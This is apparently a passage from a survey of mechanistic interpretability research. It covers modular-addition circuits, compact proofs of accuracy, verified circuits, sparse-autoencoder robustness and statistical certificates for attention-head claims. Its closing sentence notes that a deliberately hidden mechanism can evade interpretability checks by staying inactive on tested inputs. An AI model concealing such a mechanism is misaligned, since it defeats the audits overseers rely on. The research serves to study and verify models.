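- In the weights that lead to the output, ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, account for almost everything. Along each of these directions, the activations match the predicted function of *a* + *b*, with 93% to 98% of the variation explained.
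- Of the 512 units in the feed-forward layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency.
- Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores did significant damage, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

They could also follow the procedure as it developed. The network trained on 30% of the pairs and quickly memorised them, but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the five frequencies increasingly hurt its performance on the training pairs, so the network was already switching from memory to the new procedure. Its loss on the other pairs stayed flat during this time, so a held-out test would not have revealed the change.

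This evidence is unusually thorough, but it isn't a proof about the procedure. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the output scores, and nobody has derived what effect the remaining 5% can have.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A good fit can also be misleading. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that some use a procedure they call the Pizza instead of the one with the trigonometric identities, which they call the Clock.

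On an ordinary clock face, the Pizza procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 1 + 5 and 2 + 4, this point lies in the direction of 3 o'clock. For 7 + 11, which also makes 6 on a clock, it lies in the direction of 9 o'clock. All of these points are on one line through the centre, and each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the point is on. The formula for the halfway point is

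cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The second factor points in opposite directions for 1 + 5 and 7 + 11, so the network needs something like an absolute value to treat both ends of a line alike. Ordinary units can compute one easily. The Clock procedure has to multiply its inputs, which a network can do with attention.

The procedures also predict different scores for an answer *c*:

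Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

If two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the point halfway between them is the centre, so the Pizza procedure can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another.

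Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed at a constant value. Both added perfectly. In the network with fixed attention, the right answer's score depended strongly on *a* − *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they kept only one of that network's circles at a time, its accuracy dropped to zero for certain values of *a* − *b*. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the remaining scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like decent support for the Clock formula.

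Which procedure a network used depended on its width and on how much ordinary attention the researchers kept. Many networks used neither procedure in a recognisable form. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clear circles.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two procedures. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and analyzed all the units with the same frequency together. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation in those units' inputs, and the inputs formed the disc that the Pizza procedure predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract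 Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), an earlier paper by several of them, describes the shared procedure as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for reconstructing a number from its remainders.

Part of the disagreement is about how much two procedures must differ to count as distinct. Zhong and colleagues measured real differences in the output scores, but the networks could share the step that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined and differ in how evenly they handle different pairs. Anyone can confirm that both networks add correctly by checking all 3,481 inputs, without settling this disagreement.

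Researchers can also overlook a simple procedure by analysing it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a more complicated method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they replace each number with an exponent and add the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. In terms of these exponents, the networks use only a few frequencies.

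### How an explanation shortens a proof

Checking every input becomes impractical as inputs get longer. There are about 17 million sequences of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, but more than 10¹⁸ sequences of ten. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing a network's mechanism allows a shorter proof. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four such numbers. The networks had a single attention head and no feed-forward layer, and averaged 99.92% accuracy.

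The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to into the output, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

Each proof combines a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a figure from a network's weights, and the argument shows that this figure can't exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

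| What the proof does | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Uses the network's division into separate paths to check only simpler sequences | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also uses the account of what the head attends to | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof works because attention only mixes information from the numbers in the sequence. For example, if the network is right on the relevant sequences that contain 63, end in 12 and use at most one of the numbers 20 and 5, it must also be right on the sequence 20, 5, 63, 12. The program also assumes the worst-case order of the earlier numbers, so it doesn't have to check each order separately.

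The third proof treats attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. This is nearly true, because the main pattern in the attention weights is about 620 times as strong as the next one. A circuit test might replace the parts this leaves unexplained with their average, but the proof has to assume they take whatever values reduce accuracy most. Some cruder versions of this proof guaranteed an accuracy of practically zero.

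The guaranteed accuracy therefore also measures how good the explanation is. Among the shorter proofs, the bound was generally tighter for networks whose attention fitted the simple account more closely. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. This is an advantage over faithfulness scores, which can go above 100% depending on the method. But the proofs establish only a minimum accuracy, so another description of the mechanism might also fit.

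Testing the network on a few thousand random sequences would give a better estimate of its accuracy with far less work, though with some chance of being wrong. The experiment was meant to find out what makes such proofs difficult for larger networks. Gross and colleagues identify the main obstacle as small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose each of ten stages in a network adds an unexplained error of about 5 units. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and typically add up to about 16. A proof that doesn't establish how they combine has to allow for 50, and for more if later stages amplify earlier errors. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices that determine attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

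### Circuits that provably match the network

The usual ways of finding a circuit check that it matches the network on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to check whole regions. Their first guarantee concerns the input. For every picture *z* within a small distance of the chosen pictures,

|circuit(*z*) − network(*z*)| ≤ δ

where δ is the largest difference they allow between the outputs. To prove this, they join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input and calculate bounds on the difference. Their program starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the guarantee still holds. For comparison, they ran the same search with sampled pictures in place of the proof.

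| Pictures | Sampled circuits that stay within δ | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time for the proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

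Size is the number of units for the digits and the number of filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern) for the rest. All of the proved circuits stay within δ by construction and are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but the sampled search took less than a second.

A second guarantee concerns the values substituted for the components outside the circuit. The verifier allows any values those components can take across a region of inputs, rather than fixing them at zero or an average. Circuits found with zeros or averages met this standard only 33% to 63% of the time.

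Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can contain unnecessary parts even if removing any single component breaks it. Suppose two components cancel each other out. Removing only one breaks the circuit because the other's effect is no longer cancelled, but removing both makes no difference. They prove that their search avoids this problem if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions under which that holds.

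These networks are small, and the guarantees cover only pictures close to the chosen ones. The guarantees also show only that the circuit matches the network, so if the cat detector relies on lamplight, the circuit does too.

### How far a replacement network departs from GPT-2

Researchers often explain a language model by studying a more readable network trained to imitate part of it. The replacement may be a sparse autoencoder, whose recurring directions researchers also call features, or a transcoder, which imitates a feed-forward layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how well such replacements still imitate the model when a sentence is reworded.

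In one example, the most active features for a sentence about growing a culture relate to pathogens. When a synonym is substituted, they relate to workplace culture instead, and an auditor who relied on them might approve a dangerous request. In GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing a single word reduced the average overlap between the two sets of 20 most active features to 0.37, where 1 means identical sets. Rewriting the whole sentence reduced the average overlap to 0.13. Some of the change may come from GPT-2 itself, which predicted a different next word for 21% of the single-word replacements.

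To separate the two effects, Ladner and Althoff calculated how far the replacement can depart from the model. For a transcoder, they look for the smallest δ they can prove such that

|layer(*h*) − transcoder(*h*)| ≤ δ

in every entry of the output, for all activations *h* in a region around those that the reworded sentences produce. They then search for activations that make the difference as large as possible, which gives a lower limit on δ. In GPT-2, both limits were larger in later layers. The replacements therefore really do get worse there, and loose bounds alone can't explain the result.

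Ladner and Althoff next retrained the sparse autoencoder for layer 6 with the verifier's bounds as part of the training objective. This reduced the proven upper limit by about 90%. The new version also used an average of 13.9 features at a time, 81% fewer than before, which makes it easier to read. But they could still prove only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would remain among the strongest after rewording. They think the main reason is now GPT-2's own instability, since the autoencoder follows the model much more closely.

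The proofs cover one layer at a time. To verify the whole model, researchers would have to show that everything one layer can produce lies within the region they checked for the next. The regions checked so far are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6, and bounds usually become too loose to be useful when carried through several layers. The proofs also don't cover the features' labels. A small δ guarantees that two lists of numbers are close, but nobody has a specification for "relates to pathogens" or "contains a cat".

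### Networks with a few hundred parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to explain very small networks completely. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but did not succeed.

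ARC uses "explanation" to mean a way to estimate the network's accuracy by deduction from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. This is less strict than a proof, because the estimate doesn't have to assume the worst about everything unexplained. But it should be at least as accurate as an estimate from random samples with the same amount of computation.

The networks that ARC has studied most have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has ten parameters and receives two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so it has to point to the smaller one. Its choice depends on whether

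*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

is positive or negative, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the larger coefficient is always on the side that gives the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network confuses some numbers that are almost the same. The share of inputs affected is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to match this estimate.

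The number of regions grows exponentially with list length, because the network processes the numbers one at a time. For the 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers, the researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region. The 432-parameter network has 16 units, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its units do. One, for example, approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one. They used the idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is 99% accurate, but most of the trained network's units don't correspond to any unit in the handmade one.

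Most of the remaining 11 units are densely connected to one another, so the researchers couldn't study them in small groups. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how much their errors affect the final accuracy. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the organisation's new executive director, describes the long-term plan as finding such explanations for neural networks and using them to detect and correct misalignment. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still presented matching random sampling on networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters as an intermediate target that can be surprisingly hard to reach.

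## How much evidence a claim about a mechanism needs

Proofs so far cover only very small networks or small regions of inputs. For larger networks, researchers run experiments on a sample of inputs, so a result may be due to chance, as in any experiment.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions involved. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

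*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using untrained networks to catch similar mistakes. Researchers first choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy. They compute it for the trained network, then apply the whole method again to *B* copies of the network with random weights. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Both numbers in the fraction include the trained network itself. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the 101 scores, so *p* would be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time.

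One experiment trained linear probes on BERT's activations to tell positive from negative film reviews. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than the random copies only at the middle layers. Words like "terrible" help reveal whether a review is negative, and layers with random weights preserve much of the information about which words they received. The comparison therefore measures what training added, so a layer that does no better than the random copies may still contain the information.

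The test measures different things depending on which of the copy's weights are random. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a language model with 162 million parameters. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the trained network's last layers did clearly better than those on the random layers, so the trained layers had learned something about places beyond what the embeddings contained.

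This control takes little work, but it rules out only the explanation that any network with the same structure would have given the same result. The false match for the carry in Llama 3.1 would probably have passed it.

### Circuits that change with the sample

A method can also return a different circuit each time researchers run it on the same trained network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They used fast methods that estimate how much each connection matters, average the estimates over many prompts and keep the strongest connections. They repeated the search on 100 new sets of prompts, each drawn at random with replacement from the original set.

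The similarity score for two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The average score was 0.561 when the prompts were drawn with replacement. Two circuits with 20 connections each would have to share about 14 to get that score. Scores were higher with new prompts from the same source (0.790) and with reworded prompts (0.799), perhaps because a set drawn with replacement contains fewer different prompts.

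Some of the variation comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used a fast approximation, it was often larger than the mean. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that scoring connections more carefully made the circuits at least as stable, and often more stable, so some of the variation can be removed.

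The method's settings affect which circuit it finds even more than the sample does. When a Llama model had to name a later year than the one in the prompt, two variants of the same method found circuits with 10 and 28 connections, of which only 3 were shared. Both circuits disagreed with the full network on about 20% of inputs, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer either. On the indirect-object task, two circuits shared a single connection, but every circuit found for that task disagreed with the network on at least 69% of inputs, so the comparison mostly shows that the search had failed.

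Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. Their measure treats weak and strong connections alike, so circuits that look unstable might still have a stable core.

Once researchers have settled on a circuit, they can put error bars on its score. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and they fix the number of interventions in advance, about 4,600 are enough to estimate the average to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. This guarantee fails if they check the result after every hundred interventions and stop when they like it, because each check gives them another chance at a lucky result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives intervals that stay valid however often researchers check. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions where the circuit seems likely to fail, as long as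 they reweight the results to match the original mix.

### Two networks that behave alike

Error bars are useful only if the experiment can distinguish a true claim from a false one. He and colleagues constructed two networks for which a whole class of experiments cannot make this distinction.

The first network has four units that are either on or off. At each step, every unit receives the states of the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85, and otherwise do the opposite. The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is the state of unit 1 two steps later.

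Without errors, the output would always equal the input. After the first step, units 2, 3 and 4 each depend on the original states of the other three units. In the second step, unit 1 combines units 2, 3 and 4, so its own original state enters three times and each of the others enters twice. States that enter twice cancel out, which leaves the original state of unit 1.

Errors can occur in four places, and an even number of them also cancels out. The output therefore equals the input with probability

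½ [1 + (2 × 0.78 − 1)(2 × 0.80 − 1)(2 × 0.83 − 1)(2 × 0.85 − 1)] ≈ 0.578

The second network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly about 69.7% of the time. Its output is the third unit two steps later. After two copies, this equals the input with probability

½ [1 + (2 × 0.697 − 1)²] ≈ 0.578

Setting the input and reading the output after two steps gives the same statistics for both networks, even after a million trials. But the signal passes through all the other units in the first network and along a single path in the second. The networks also differ in integrated information, a measure of how much a system depends on the connections between its parts, which is 0.28 bits for the first and zero for the second.

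Recording one interior unit is enough to tell the networks apart. If the first network is the real one, the odds in its favour reach 20 to 1 after about 17 trials on average, or after about four if all four units are recorded. Reading the output after one or three steps would also work, because the networks' outputs match only after two. But He and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of steps, every recurrent network of this kind has a counterpart without loops that behaves identically.

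### The nearest mechanism that would make the claim false

He and colleagues define a certificate as a rule that may stop after any trial and assert a claim, with a probability of at most α of asserting it if it is false. α is the error level, for example 5%.

Suppose the claim is true of the real mechanism, and consider a rival mechanism that would make it false. If an outcome *x* has probability *P*(*x*) under the real mechanism and *Q*(*x*) under the rival, then log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) measures how strongly that outcome favours the real one. The average over trials is

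KL(*P*, *Q*) = Σₓ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

with natural logarithms. It is zero if both mechanisms predict the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The information distance *D*\* is this average for the rival that is hardest to distinguish from the real mechanism, when researchers use the best mix of the experiments available to them:

*D*\* = max over mixes *w*, min over rivals, of Σₐ *wₐ* KL(*Pₐ*, *Qₐ*)

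where *wₐ* is the share of trials spent on experiment *a*. For the claim that the four-unit network has positive integrated information, *D*\* is zero if researchers can only set the input and read the output after two steps. No certificate can then assert the claim with a probability above α, however many trials it uses.

If *D*\* is positive, it determines a minimum cost. Suppose a certificate is sure to assert the true claim eventually and needs *N* trials on average. Against the hardest rival, those trials provide at most *N* × *D*\* of evidence on average. The certificate asserts the claim with probability 1 under the real mechanism and at most α under the rival, so the mere fact that it asserted the claim is worth at least log(1/α) of evidence. The full record of the trials can't contain less evidence than this one fact about it. Therefore *N* × *D*\* ≥ log(1/α), or

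*N* ≥ log(1/α) / *D*\*

He and colleagues applied this to attention heads, mainly on the indirect-object task. They patched in some heads' outputs at the last word from a second prompt, in which the other name is repeated. Such a swap succeeds if the model then prefers the second prompt's answer. Suppose a set of heads counts as sufficient if swaps succeed more than 90% of the time, and the true rate for one set is 92%. The nearest mechanism that would make the claim false has a rate of exactly 90%, so

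*D*\* = 0.92 log(0.92/0.90) + 0.08 log(0.08/0.10) ≈ 0.00237

For an error level of 5%, log(1/α) is about 3.00, and a certificate needs at least 1,260 swaps on average. The minimum rises quickly as the true rate approaches the threshold:

| True success rate | Minimum average number of swaps |
|---|---|
| 98% | 58 |
| 95% | 180 |
| 92% | 1,260 |
| 91% | 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 21,000 |

Near the threshold, halving the gap to it roughly quadruples the evidence needed. He and colleagues prove that the evidence required by suitable tests approaches the minimum possible as the error level α gets smaller. At an error level of 5%, their simulated tests of claims about Pythia-160m typically needed 2.3 times the minimum.

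The number of swaps needed depends on how close the success rates are to the threshold, not on how much the competing circuits differ in size. If the threshold is 90%, the best pair of heads succeeds 89.9% of the time, and some set of three succeeds 99% of the time, then the smallest sufficient set has three heads. But a tiny change in the network could make a pair sufficient, so ruling out pairs would take a very large number of swaps.

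### Some three heads, or no two

Researchers can show that some set of three heads suffices by finding one that works, but to show that no two heads suffice, they have to rule out every pair. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs. If swaps succeeded 30% of the time for every pair, ruling out one pair would take about 3 swaps, and ruling out all of them about 30,000. A single pair for which swaps succeeded 89% of the time would add another 5,500 swaps.

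In the smallest Qwen2.5 model that He and colleagues tested, which has about half a billion parameters, 100 swaps were enough to certify that some set of three heads suffices for questions about the capitals of countries. But certifying that no single head suffices took 800 swaps, and certifying that none of the 56,280 pairs does took about 114,000.

Searching for a set of three that works carries a different risk, because one of the many candidates may look good only by chance. Some of the models have up to 10²⁶ sets of the relevant sizes. He and colleagues therefore count only evidence collected after the search proposes a set. Each proposed set gets a running score that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow if the set is insufficient. They certify the claim when a weighted average of these scores reaches 20. If no set suffices, the chance that the average ever reaches 20 is at most 1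 in 20.

The weights depend on the order of the proposals. The fifth has a weight of 1/30, so it needs a score of 600 if the others contribute nothing. That is only about twice as much evidence on the logarithmic scale, and the required score doesn't depend on how many other sets exist. Ruling out all pairs requires no such correction. If some pair does suffice, the researchers would have to wrongly rule out that pair to conclude that none does, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

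### Ten training runs

He and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. All ten final models were 91% to 99% accurate on the indirect-object task. A single head was sufficient in two of the models, four models needed two heads, and three needed three. In the tenth, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads, though the search could have missed a set of three or four.

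A fixed threshold exaggerates small differences, since success rates of 89.9% and 90.1% lead to different set sizes. But the best single head had a success rate of 99.4% in one run and 23.6% in another, and no choice of threshold could explain that difference. Other tasks varied too. The search found sufficient sets of two to four heads for subject-verb agreement, and none smaller than twelve for continuing a repeated sequence.

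The mechanism also changed during training while accuracy remained high. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onward. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set found grew from one head to five. A certificate therefore covers only the version of the network that researchers tested.

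These sets are much smaller than the 26-head circuit Wang and colleagues found for the same task in GPT-2 small. In that model, He and colleagues needed only three heads. The swaps leave the rest of the network running, so they identify heads whose outputs at the last word can determine the answer, but not the earlier heads that find the names and detect which one is repeated.

He and colleagues also tested the usual practice of estimating a success rate from a batch of prompts and comparing it with the threshold. They used 855 claims that one head fewer would be enough, all false for the sets the search had proposed. With 100 prompts, this practice accepted a false claim 12% of the time. For claims that were false by at most two percentage points, it did so 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 15% with 2,000. The certificate accepted false claims in 163 of 171,000 simulated tests, or about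 0.1%.

Chance can easily produce errors of this size. If the true rate is 89%, an estimate from 100 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points and exceeds 90% about a third of the time. Testing several sets of prompts and keeping the best result makes an overestimate more likely.

### Certified claims in larger models

For these small models, He and colleagues knew the true success rates on a fixed collection of prompts. They then tested seven larger models, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, for which they didn't have these rates. The tasks were the indirect-object task, naming capitals and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for candidate sets of heads and estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot study. They recorded their claims and how much testing they expected each certificate to need before running it on new prompts.

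Researchers certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps each. Every certified set also exceeded its threshold on a separate sample. The number of swaps needed fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certificates, so researchers can use a pilot study to judge fairly well whether testing a claim is feasible.

The high success rate doesn't mean that most published claims about circuits are true. He and colleagues chose claims that the pilot study already supported, and ran only the tests they predicted would be practical to run. The search and the pilot study also used about 8 million swaps, compared with 340,000 in the final tests for the 220 certificates.

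The exact size of the smallest sufficient set of attention heads is known for six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For naming capitals, the set has two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in each of the models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion, although all three are at least 99.9% accurate.

### The same heads, a different algorithm or prompt

A certificate that three heads suffice is weak evidence about which algorithm the network uses. The heads could be passing on an answer that earlier parts of the network computed, and there are many ways those parts could have computed it. They could even have used a shortcut and picked the name that appears only once, since that name is always the right one in these prompts.

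The certificate also covers only the average over the population of prompts that researchers draw from. The GPT-2 prompts used by He and colleagues came from twelve templates. If the templates are equally common, a set of heads could fail on every prompt from one template and still succeed on 91.7% of prompts overall.

Wu and colleagues found evidence that wording can matter this much. They looked for circuits in GPT-2 small on individual prompts that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, with a lot of overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one example, patching a circuit found on another prompt should have made a plural verb more likely, but it made a singular verb more likely. Méloux and colleagues had found much more overlap after rewording, but they didn't reword the prompts for this task,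 and they averaged over whole sets of prompts.

A claim about a mechanism also depends on the mix of interventions used to test it. Asiaee gives the example of swapping each part of a simplified model's internal state with probability 0.1 or 0.5. Swapping with probability 0.5 disturbs the network far more, and passing the test at 0.1 doesn't guarantee passing it at 0.5. Researchers can widen the mix of prompts and interventions and run the certificate again, but a deliberately hidden mechanism can defeat such checks by staying inactive on everything the researchers try.
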